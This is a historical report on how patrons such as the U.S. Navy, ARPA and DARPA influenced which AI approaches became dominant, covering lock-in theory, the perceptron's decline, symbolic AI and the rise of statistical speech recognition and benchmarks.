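# How funders and customers shaped which approach to AI became dominant

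## How a funder can decide which approach to AI wins

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems, following speech or driving a car. Researchers have worked on it under that name since the mid-1950s and have never agreed on how to do it. Some wrote rules by hand. Others built programs that learn, from examples or by trial and error, and some insisted on giving the program a body. In 2026 the language model dominates the field. The usual explanation is that it worked better than the other approaches, but funders may also have influenced the outcome, because they wanted particular things in return for their money. These funders have ranged from the U.S. Navy in the 1950s to venture capital firms today.

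In this report, a patron is whoever pays for research, whether an agency, a parent company, an investor, a donor or a customer. A paradigm is a shared approach to building AI, with its own methods, typical problems and measures of success. The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time extending a framework they already accept. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) finds much the same habit among AI researchers, except that a type of AI model is a tool rather than a theory, so no single observation can refute it. Researchers drop it when something else looks more promising, so whoever decides what counts as promising has considerable influence over which approach they choose.

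### The competing approaches

Symbolic AI builds intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules that people write. A symbolic medical program might contain the rule that a fever and a stiff neck together are reason to suspect meningitis. Anyone can read the rule and correct it, but someone has to write it, along with all its exceptions.

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules. Training adjusts the strength of each connection so that the output moves closer to the right answer. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, usually on large datasets and chips that do many calculations at once.

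Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they learn from an enormous amount of existing writing. The resulting model can answer questions, write, and act by issuing commands as text. Language models are part of deep learning, but they also count as a paradigm of their own because they have their own data, methods and tests.

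Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a reward or none, and shifts toward actions that earn more. Games suit this method well because the score is unambiguous and a computer can play millions of rounds against itself without breaking anything. Robotics lacks both advantages, and a robot must sense and move in the physical world, where trials are slow and mistakes cost money. Roboticists have borrowed from all the other approaches, but the belief that intelligence has to be worked out through a body distinguishes robotics as a paradigm.

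### What a patron controls

A funder's most obvious power is choosing whom to pay. A grant to a laboratory pays for salaries and doctoral places, and the laboratory's graduates know its methods best. Dotan and Milli describe how, once many researchers commit to one type of model, they work on the problems it handles badly, look for solutions within it, and push for the data, software and chips it needs.

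A funder can also decide what counts as progress, often through a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and score used to compare methods. Dotan and Milli describe two hypothetical models, one that does better with little data and one that does better with a lot. A funder with a small dataset and one with a huge dataset could each test the models fairly and choose different ones. Their real example is ImageNet, a database of over 14 million images. They argue that its 2012 contest moved researchers to deep learning and, at the same time, to judging all methods with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions under which deep learning does best.

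Third, funders can influence which approach wins through the equipment they pay for. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), a new generation of chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so most researchers use chips developed for someone else's purposes rather than ordering one to suit their own ideas.

A patron who wants results in two years will favour a method that produces something in that time, even if a slower method would have overtaken it in ten. Some patrons are also customers, who want to buy the system itself and care about how it performs in one use. Such interests can even shape how researchers define their goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "goal lottery" for cases where incentives or luck lead researchers to adopt a goal with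 too little scientific, engineering or social merit. One of its examples is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which is based on outperforming people at "most economically valuable work".

A funder can do any of this without having an opinion about AI methods, and a buyer with a use in mind can select an approach without knowing there were alternatives.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

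A funder's choice of technology can last after the money runs out or the funder loses interest. The standard explanation is lock-in, in which an early lead makes one technology hard to displace, whether or not it is the best. The economist Brian Arthur gave the idea its best-known mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after an earlier version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

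Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Each adopter must choose on arrival and keeps the choice for good. There are two kinds: R-types have a natural preference for A, and S-types for B. Both technologies improve with use, so the payoff to a new adopter rises with the number who chose the same technology before. Write n_A and n_B for those numbers. Then

- an R-type gets a_R + r·n_A from A, and b_R + r·n_B from B, where a_R is larger than b_R;
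- an S-type gets a_S + s·n_A from A, and b_S + s·n_B from B, where b_S is larger than a_S.

The positive numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds. An S-type will choose A instead of B once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. Likewise, everyone chooses B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

*Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, adapts figures from Arthur in which each adopter's favourite technology starts at 10 points and the other at 8. Every ten earlier adopters of a technology add one point to it, so lock-in takes a lead of more than 20 adopters. If each earlier adopter adds one point instead, a lead of three is enough, and the example is small enough to follow by hand. Here are the same eight people, four who favour each technology, arriving in one order and then in the reverse order.

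| Place in line | First queue | A pays / B pays | Takes | Reversed queue | A pays / B pays | Takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 / 8 | A | S | 8 / 10 | B |
| 2 | S | 9 / 10 | B | S | 8 / 11 | B |
| 3 | R | 11 / 9 | A | S | 8 / 12 | B |
| 4 | R | 12 / 9 | A | R | 10 / 11 | B |
| 5 | R | 13 / 9 | A | R | 10 / 12 | B |
| 6 | S | 12 / 11 | A | R | 10 / 13 | B |
| 7 | S | 13 / 11 | A | S | 8 / 16 | B |
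| 8 | S | 14 / 11 | A | R | 10 / 15 | B |

The first queue ends with seven adoptions of A and one of B. The reversed queue ends with eight adoptions of B, even though the adopters' tastes and the technologies are the same.

If the types arrive at random with equal odds, A's lead goes up or down by one with each adopter until one technology is three ahead. At the start, A has a one-half chance of taking the market. If a patron buys A once before the queue forms, that chance rises to two thirds. A second purchase raises it to five sixths, and a third makes A's victory certain. These figures assume that an adopter who sees equal payoffs follows natural preference. A patron who waits needs a larger subsidy. At the end of the reversed queue, even an R-type, who likes A, would get 10 points from A and 16 from B, so winning over that one person would take a subsidy worth more than six points. Arthur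 concludes that small subsidies to an excluded technology do nothing, while large ones can drive out the technology that was winning.

If the gains from use level off in the model, the two technologies may share the market. The model also rests on the assumptions that adopters look only at today's payoffs and that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Critics have challenged both assumptions, which matter a great deal here because a patron is someone who promotes a technology.

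The dispute centres on a variant in which everyone has the same tastes and the worse technology wins. A is worth 10 points at the start and gains one with every ten adoptions. B is worth only 4 at the start but gains three. B would draw level after 30 adoptions, and after 90 it would be worth 31 to A's 19. Nobody finds this out, because the first adopter chooses A for its higher starting value, and each later adopter sees that A's value has risen while B's is still 4. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, reply that somebody who could foresee the later values would have a strong reason to intervene. B's owner could sell at a loss to early customers and recover the money afterwards. They sort dependence on the past into three degrees. In the first, the early choice persists but does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice but could not have known better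 at the time. In the third, people passed over a better option that they knew of and could have reached, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens much. Puffert answers that most cases of interest to historians involve poor foresight, where nobody could have known which technology to rescue.

This argument is partly irrelevant to a history of AI funding, because a patron can decide the outcome in all three degrees, including the harmless one. It is much harder to tell whether the patron decided badly than whether the patron decided at all.

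### The Navy and the light-water reactor

Nuclear power is the standard example of a military patron determining a civilian design. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. In the 1950s this design had serious rivals, including reactors that used heavy water (water containing deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen) and reactors that used gas and graphite. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light water was probably the inferior technology and that it won largely because the U.S. Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily to power submarines.

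The Navy's programme, under Admiral Hyman Rickover, gave the design its head start. Rickover turned to Shippingport, an early civilian plant, as a fallback when a reactor for an aircraft carrier looked likely to be shelved. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government's nuclear agency, wanted more research before anyone built it, but lost the argument. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had another 33 under construction. Experience made later plants cheaper. Cowan cites one estimate that costs fell by 12 percent after the first plant and a further 4 percent after the second.

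Westinghouse and General Electric then offered electricity companies complete plants at a fixed price and covered any cost overruns themselves. This looks much like the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis propose, except that the sellers used it to promote the technology that was already ahead. Electricity companies ordered reactors far larger than operating experience supported. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor that had run for a full year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor on order that year was to produce 926.

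Cowan's own notes give some reason to doubt that light water was worse. In a 1954 comparison of projected costs, one light-water design was the cheapest, at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, and the most expensive alternative was 10.3. The comparison came with a warning that even this gap might fall within the margin of error. Heavy-water reactors did better than light-water ones in later operating records, but the size of the difference depends on whether one averages over reactors or over countries. A buyer in the 1950s could have chosen light water in good faith, so the case fits the second degree better than the third.

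The Navy also had good reasons to choose light water. It tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that it was less reliable than the water-cooled ones. Light water therefore won a test on merit, but the test was for a submarine engine, and an electricity company doesn't need a reactor that fits inside a submarine.

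Federal support for reactors also came from outside the Navy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes a federal policy that directed the development of civilian reactors and gave utilities incentives to invest in them. The Atomic Energy Commission did about a fifth of all federal research and development just after the war, and power reactors took around 40 percent of its research budget. The government also limited the industry's liability for accidents. This evidence is consistent with Cowan's argument that government patronage mattered. His argument that the Navy was the decisive patron is weaker, because civilian agencies and the two manufacturers could have backed another design later and did not.

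### Merit, or the machines to hand

The main alternative to explaining AI's history by its funders and customers is that the winning method was simply better. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this argument in a short 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that, over seventy years, general methods that can use increasing amounts of computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Researchers build in what they know about chess or speech, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls. A cruder method built on search or learning overtakes theirs because computation has become so much cheaper. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy putting their own understanding into the machine.

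If Sutton is right, funders could delay the result but not change it. But his argument concerns the long run, and he concedes that hand-built knowledge produces results first, so a funder with a short deadline would rationally back the losing approach, perhaps for decades. His argument also favors a class of methods without singling out any one of them. Game-playing reinforcement learning and language models both use computing power very successfully. The Bitter Lesson can explain why learning beat hand-written rules, but it is much less useful for explaining why language models beat game-playing systems.

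Hooker also starts from AI's dependence on computing, but concludes that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this a "hardware lottery". The main algorithms behind deep learning existed decades before most researchers took it seriously. Ordinary processors were good at following complicated instructions one after another but poor at the huge batches of simple multiplications that neural networks require. Graphics processors, which could do this work, came from the video game market. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

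Millions of people who wanted better-looking games may therefore have been among the decisive funders of deep learning. Hardware has continued to affect which designs are practical. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to fix known weaknesses in image recognition. It runs tolerably on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that now dominate. This does not prove that capsule networks deserved to win, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Still, whoever pays for more computing power is always paying for a particular kind of computer.

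### What to ask of each case

If the winning method was already beating its rivals before it was funded, the funder probably followed the evidence. If it had sat unused for years and took off once someone paid for it, money or computers made the difference, though Sutton would expect the same pattern from cheaper computing alone. The light-water reactor, for example, was one design among several until the Navy turned it into an industry.

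A fair trial of rival approaches to AI requires comparable funding, suitable equipment, enough time, and a measure of success that does not favour one side from the start. Trials in AI have seldom met all of these conditions, but a method that lost in an unfair trial may still have lost on merit.

Comparing the choices of different patrons is the nearest thing to an experiment that history offers. Merit is the likelier explanation if patrons with different wants independently arrive at the same method, and patronage is likelier if each gets the method that suits its own wants. But patrons watch each other, so their choices may not be independent. In nuclear power, Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors and Canada with heavy-water ones, and France later switched to light water. Cowan found that American utilities took Europe's willingness to abandon its own designs as evidence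 that light water was good, while Europeans took the rush of American orders as evidence of the same.

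## Military funding and the decline of neural networks, 1957 to 1973

In the late 1950s, the U.S. Navy paid for the first important neural network machine, while its submarine programme was giving light-water reactors a head start. Unlike the reactors, neural networks did not become dominant. Within ten years, most of the people who built such machines had moved to other subjects, and symbolic AI, which had a much richer military funder, dominated the field.

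### The Navy's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron as a simplified model of how a brain learns to recognise things. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds science for the Navy, paid for the first full machine, the Mark I. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark I as filling a room. Fixed wires, mostly laid at random, ran from 400 light sensors to 512 "association units", each of which responded to some pattern in the few sensors it was wired to. Adjustable connections ran from the association units to eight response units, which gave the answer. Small motors turned dials to set the strength, or weight, of each adjustable connection.

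A response unit adds up the weights of its active connections and fires if the total reaches a threshold. After each example, a trainer compares the output with the right answer and applies a simple rule:

- if the unit stayed silent when it should have fired, add a fixed amount to the weight of every active connection;
- if it fired when it should have stayed silent, subtract the same amount from each of them;
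- if it was right, change nothing.

Suppose a unit has two inputs and should fire only when both are on. The threshold is 1, both weights start at 0, and each correction changes a weight by 0.3. With both inputs on, the total is 0 and the unit wrongly fails to fire, so both weights rise to 0.3. The next total, 0.6, is still too low, so the weights rise to 0.6. After these two corrections, the unit fires when both inputs are on, since the total is 1.2, but not when only one is on, since the total is 0.6. Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that the rule always succeeds after a finite number of corrections if some setting of the weights solves the problem.

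For some problems no such setting exists. The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. The four possible inputs require that

- neither on, stay silent: 0 < θ
- first on, fire: w₁ ≥ θ
- second on, fire: w₂ ≥ θ
- both on, stay silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, which contradicts the fourth line.

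An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the exclusive-or problem. The unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With w₁ and w₂ at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a single input gives 1 and the output fires, but both together give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not. Neural network researchers knew this early. J. K. Hawkins published both the problem and the multilayer solution in a 1961 review, and added that nobody knew how to train the extra layer. Rosenblatt's rule works because the trainer knows what the output should have been, but it doesn't specify what a unit in the middle should have done.

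Little of this caution reached the public. In July 1958, before the Mark I existed, Rosenblatt and ONR showed the press an IBM computer that learned to tell squares on the left of a field from squares on the right, getting 97 out of 100 correct. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant, told Olazaran that ONR welcomed the coverage because a government office has to show people what it does with their money. ONR was therefore partly responsible for Rosenblatt's reputation for exaggeration. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt listed fifteen problems that perceptrons still faced.

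### ARPA and its three laboratories

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Pentagon had created in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, opened a computing office in 1962. Its first director was J. C. R. Licklider, a former faculty member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Licklider argued that AI was central to ARPA's mission because advanced command-and-control systems, which commanders use to gather information and direct their forces, would depend on it. His broad view of AI included pattern recognition, the perceptron's speciality, so the military purpose did not rule out neural networks.

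Licklider's way of choosing grantees had more effect on which approach received the money. He preferred to back people he trusted rather than projects with set results. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes ARPA supporting well-connected groups without formal competitive review or specific deliverables. Licklider went back to MIT to run Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing programme, and later returned to ARPA for a second term as director. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes government funders of the period more generally as giving AI huge grants with little oversight, on the understanding that it was a basic science whose researchers should set their own direction.

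The researchers ARPA trusted were mostly at MIT, Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University) and Stanford. Marvin Minsky led AI research at MIT, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie, and John McCarthy at Stanford after he left MIT in 1963. All four favoured symbolic AI, including Minsky, who had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks in 1954. ARPA could therefore select an approach to AI just by choosing which researchers to fund.

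Project MAC, an ARPA programme, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, or about $770,000 a year. Marvin Denicoff, a former ONR official, told Olazaran that ONR had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer when ARPA could fund hundreds of thousands or even millions. Project MAC's annual AI spending was at least fifteen times the sum Denicoff remembered. Olazaran cites an estimate by the sociologist James Fleck that ARPA provided about 75 percent of American AI funding in the decade from 1964.

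ARPA's grants also covered computers, which were too expensive for most other groups. A symbolic AI researcher with a computer could write a program and see whether it worked. Neural network researchers spent much of their time inventing adjustable connections, which they made from motors, electroplated resistors and magnetic cores. A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built the largest machine of the period, Minos, with 6,600 adjustable connections, and did not get a computer for simulations until 1964.

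But symbolic AI had results before ARPA began funding it. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist was proving theorems in 1956, with Air Force money, and ONR had supported both the Carnegie work and Rosenblatt's. ARPA's managers could reasonably think they were backing the approach that was ahead. The Army paid for Minos and saw little return. In one test, the machine had to sort 75 military map symbols into 15 categories. It was still making about five mistakes per pass after 75 passes through the set, when the projector broke and the test ended.

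### What Minsky and Papert proved

Around 1963, Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just joined him at MIT, set out to establish what perceptrons could not do. Competition for money was one of their motives. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines although the existing ones "didn't seem to be going anywhere", and Papert later wrote that funding and effort were being wasted on misguided applications.

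Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) deals with machines like Rosenblatt's, with one layer of adjustable weights. They assumed that each association unit receives input from only a small part of the picture, since otherwise these units could do the difficult part of the computation. They defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of picture points from which any one unit receives input. They proved that deciding whether the number of dark points is odd or even requires at least one unit that receives input from every point; exclusive-or is the two-point case. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece, the order must keep growing as the picture gets larger.

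A simpler proof covers perceptrons whose units each see only a small circle. Imagine four long drawings that differ only at their ends, which are too far apart for any unit to see both. The first drawing is in two pieces. Altering its left end joins them, and so does altering its right end, but altering both leaves two pieces again. Let T be the total reaching the response unit for the first drawing, and let a and b be what the left and right alterations add. If the unit is to fire only for connected figures, then

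- T < θ
- T + a ≥ θ
- T + b ≥ θ
- T + a + b < θ

The first two inequalities imply that a is positive. Adding a to the third therefore puts T + a + b above the threshold, which contradicts the fourth. When T is zero, these are the same inequalities as for exclusive-or.

Minsky and Papert also pointed out that an ordinary computer program solves both problems easily, with very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are no better at them than perceptrons. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph contains an odd or even number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception. Block's reply fairly defends the perceptron as a model of the brain, but it would have been less persuasive to a funder who wanted a machine to read aerial photographs.

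Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. Many readers missed the difference between the judgement and the proofs. The course chapter *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* compares the theorems with the conclusions people drew from them. For example, people took a proof that perceptrons of limited order cannot detect connectedness to mean that neural networks are useless for vision.

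### Whether money or technology decided it

Neural network research was already in trouble when the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University, which had its own family of neural networks, had largely turned to other work by about 1966, and SRI stopped working on neural networks at around the same time. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. These dates do not fit well with the familiar account, found in IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), that the book triggered the first "AI winter", a long break in neural network research with a fall in funding. Minsky's arguments may have done damage earlier, though, because he had been making the same criticisms at conferences for years.

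The theorems covered one kind of perceptron, so they did not logically justify abandoning all neural networks. Olazaran's explanation for why people did so is institutional. He argues that symbolic AI by then had ARPA's money, the computers and the leading laboratories, while Rosenblatt had few allies left to respond on his behalf. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, he again attributes the official verdict to the establishment of symbolic AI, with its own system for allocating resources and its own structure of authority.

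The history of SRI supports him. When the Army's money for Minos was running out, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. The group then proposed a mobile robot, Shakey, that would plan its actions with symbols. Charles Rosen, who led the effort, recalled that persuading ARPA took up to two years, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. ARPA then supported the robot for six or seven years. Yet Rosen said that progress on neural networks had been getting harder and no longer looked worth the trouble, and his colleague Nils Nilsson thought they had gone about as far as they could.

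Olazaran's method makes this kind of evidence hard to weigh. He adopts a principle from the sociology of science that technical superiority results from the end of a controversy and so cannot cause it. This rules out, before any look at the record, the rival explanation that neural networks declined for technical reasons. Yet his own interviews are the best evidence for that explanation. Rosenblatt, Widrow and the SRI group all tried to train networks with more than one adjustable layer, and all failed. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He left because his learning rule was working very well in antennas that could ignore a jamming signal, not because anyone cut off his funds.

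The hardware was poor too. Rosenblatt called the Mark I's motors and hand-wired panels "intolerable solutions for very large systems", and Yovits doubted that a large machine would have achieved anything even with funding. But hardware was probably the lesser obstacle. Some of the demonstrations that revived neural networks in the 1980s used fewer connections than Minos had, although they ran on much faster computers. The researchers of the 1960s lacked a method for training weights deep in the network. Their units either fired or did not, so a slight change to one of these weights usually left the output unchanged, and the researchers could not tell whether it had helped. The later method used units whose output varies smoothly, and Olazaran notes that its inventors developed it as a generalisation of the rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960.

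The technical explanation accounts well for why the projects stalled in the mid-1960s, but it explains much less well why so few people kept looking for the missing training method. Symbolic AI also had failures, such as Simon's 1960 prediction that within 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. ARPA gave its laboratories time to recover from such failures, but no funder of comparable size did the same for neural networks. More money might not have produced the training method any sooner, but it would have kept more people working on the problem.

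### New demands from patrons, 1969 to 1973

ARPA also began to demand more from the AI laboratories it funded. In 1969, amid opposition to the Vietnam War and to military influence over universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell. But Lawrence Roberts, who became head of the computing office that year, gave AI its own budget line, which he then had to justify, and researchers faced more requests for interim reports and tangible results. According to Haigh, Congress went further in 1973 and explicitly barred ARPA from funding research not directly related to military needs.

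Rosenblatt had no such protection. After he died in a sailing accident in 1971, Richard O'Brien, the head of his division at Cornell University, said that Rosenblatt had recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, and that the Mansfield Amendment had ended them. This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's much smaller figures, but Rosenblatt was also studying memory in rats and ways to detect planets around other stars, and O'Brien may have been counting the grants for all of his research. Rosenblatt's involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War had kept him from obtaining a security clearance, which probably didn't help once military agencies had to show a military use for their grants.

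In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university science, commissioned a review of AI from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. According to Haigh, the review was meant to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre. Lighthill's 1973 report endorsed practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. British support for AI then fell, mainly in robotics.

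American funders also cut robotics projects, including Shakey, but Haigh doubts that Lighthill's attack on one laboratory set off an international collapse. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so the few laboratories that had depended on ARPA may still have suffered real hardship. Lighthill's report did less harm to neural networks than to robots. He had classed neural network research as part of the study of the brain, which he approved of, and it stayed relatively strong in Europe through the 1970s among neuroscientists and psychologists.

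## DARPA's speech recognition contests and the move to statistical methods, 1971 to 2005

In 1971, as ARPA's laboratories began to face requests for tangible results, Lawrence Roberts started Speech Understanding Research, a five-year programme with a numerical target. It aimed to produce a computer that could follow continuous speech, in which people don't pause between words. The next year, ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. Over the following three decades, it moved from funding a few trusted laboratories to running contests on shared data, and speech researchers replaced hand-written rules with statistical methods. The contests helped these methods become dominant, but researchers had invented them well before the first contest.

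### Speech Understanding Research

Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Koch and Peterson blame his attacks for much of the field's later lack of funding. According to the National Research Council, Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. An advisory board that included Newell and Licklider cut this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five. The main contractors included Carnegie Mellon, SRI and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts.

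Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built a series of experimental systems that it expected to throw away, as Reddy explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and tested guesses on a shared "blackboard". When someone dictated chess moves, the meaning module used the position of the pieces to rule out impossible moves. Hearsay-II developed this design further. HARPY's builders instead compiled their knowledge of pronunciation and grammar into one network, in which each path was a permitted sentence. The program followed only the most promising paths.

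In September 1976, HARPY misunderstood 5 percent of sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, while the target allowed up to 10 percent. It also ran about ten times faster than required. BBN's HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", understood only about half of its test sentences, but it used a much freer grammar. HEARSAY-II's error rate depended heavily on the grammar, rising from 16 percent of sentences with the simple one HARPY used to 42 percent with a more complex one.

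Nobody had settled the details of testing at the start, so DARPA's managers and the researchers could not agree whether the programme had succeeded. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), reports 91 percent sentence accuracy for HARPY, but for only five speakers. A system that SRI had built with another contractor never went through the tests. DARPA cancelled the planned second five years of the programme. Licklider thought the project had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it".

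### How a statistical recogniser works

Dragon, one of Carnegie Mellon's experimental systems, had no expert knowledge of chess or any other subject. James Baker, a graduate student, demonstrated it in 1974. It was the first system for connected speech to use a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of an imaginary machine that moves through a series of states, roughly one for each sound in a word. One set of probabilities gives the chance that the machine stays in a state or moves to the next. Another gives the chance that each state produces a particular sound measurement. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser has only the measurements.

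Take an invented word with two states, a hissing consonant followed by a vowel. The machine starts in the first state and must end in the second. At each step it has an even chance of staying in the first state or moving on, and once in the second it stays there. The first state produces a hiss with probability 0.8 and a vowel sound with probability 0.2. For the second state the figures are 0.1 and 0.9. If the microphone picks up hiss, hiss, vowel, the machine could have followed either of two paths:

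- first, first, second: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.144
- first, second, second: 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.1) × (1 × 0.9) = 0.036

The total, 0.18, is the probability that this word would produce these sounds. A recogniser repeats the calculation for other words and compares the results. To save computation, it can use only the most probable path, as Dragon did.

Training estimates the probabilities from recordings, repeatedly adjusting them to make the recorded sounds more probable given the words people spoke. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues, 1989) describes BBN's later system, in which training needed only a list of the words in each recording, so nobody had to mark where one sound ended and the next began.

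Sound alone often leaves two candidates close together, so the recogniser also asks which words are likely to follow one another. By Bayes' rule, the best transcription is the one with the highest value of

P(sounds | words) × P(words).

The first term comes from the hidden Markov model. The simplest way to estimate the second is to count pairs of words in a large collection of text. Suppose that "the" occurs 1,000 times, followed by "ships" 20 times and by "chips" 10 times. "Ships" occurs 100 times, followed by "sailed" five times, while "chips sailed" never occurs. A probability of zero would rule out an unseen pair entirely, so the system gives it a small probability, here 0.001.

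| | "the ships sailed" | "the chips sailed" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the sounds | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Noun after "the" | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "sailed" after the noun | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.000004 | 0.00000006 |

"Chips" fits the sounds better, but the sentence about ships scores about 67 times higher overall, and the recogniser gets this result without any information about what a ship is.

### The Bakers, IBM and the language model

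The mathematics came from outside AI. L. E. Baum and J. A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses are credited with introducing the theory, according to the National Research Council, and Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces the approach to government-sponsored cryptography work in the 1960s. James Baker and his wife Janet became interested in speech as students at Rockefeller University, where they saw it as a problem of finding patterns in waveforms. They moved to Carnegie Mellon because it had the computers and the experts. Most of those experts were trying to give their programs more context, such as who was speaking and what that person might want to say. A later account quoted by the National Research Council describes the Bakers' system as having "no intelligence. Nothing but numbers".

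Dragon, a statistical system, got 51 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks, compared with 69 percent for Hearsay-I, but it was five to ten times slower. HARPY's designers then borrowed Dragon's single network but left out its transition probabilities. HARPY became the programme's most successful system, though it was not fully statistical.

In 1975 the Bakers joined IBM, one of the few other organisations working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. Their program there could recognise 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode a sentence. They left in 1979, frustrated that IBM would not develop something simpler to sell, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. IBM carried on with its own money after DARPA had stopped. Its group under Frederick Jelinek developed n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, such as the previous two in a trigram model.

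Speech researchers called this part of a recogniser the language model. Today's language models make the same kind of prediction, but with a neural network and far more context. Schwartz and colleagues report that IBM used about 250 million words to estimate trigrams for office correspondence. BBN, which was working on a naval system that did not yet exist, could expect perhaps 1,000 sample sentences. It had to group similar words, so that a sentence about one ship counted as evidence about every other ship. IBM had plenty of text because it had chosen to work on office dictation.

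### A contest with one score

By 1985 DARPA was ready to fund speech recognition again, with money from Strategic Computing, its large AI programme of the 1980s. According to Koch and Peterson, the programme manager Allen Sears had only a small budget and wanted to see immediately what the money was buying. He proposed a competition to transcribe recordings that were new to the entrants. The most accurate system would win the grant, and every entrant would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who came to DARPA from the National Security Agency, adopted and extended the idea. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Wayne with restarting the funding and doubts that any programme without this emphasis on evaluation could have won funding in America at the time.

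This arrangement became known as the common task method and is the origin of the modern AI benchmark. All entrants work on the same problem with the same training data. A neutral organiser holds back the test data and scores all entries by the same rules, and the entrants then explain their methods to one another.

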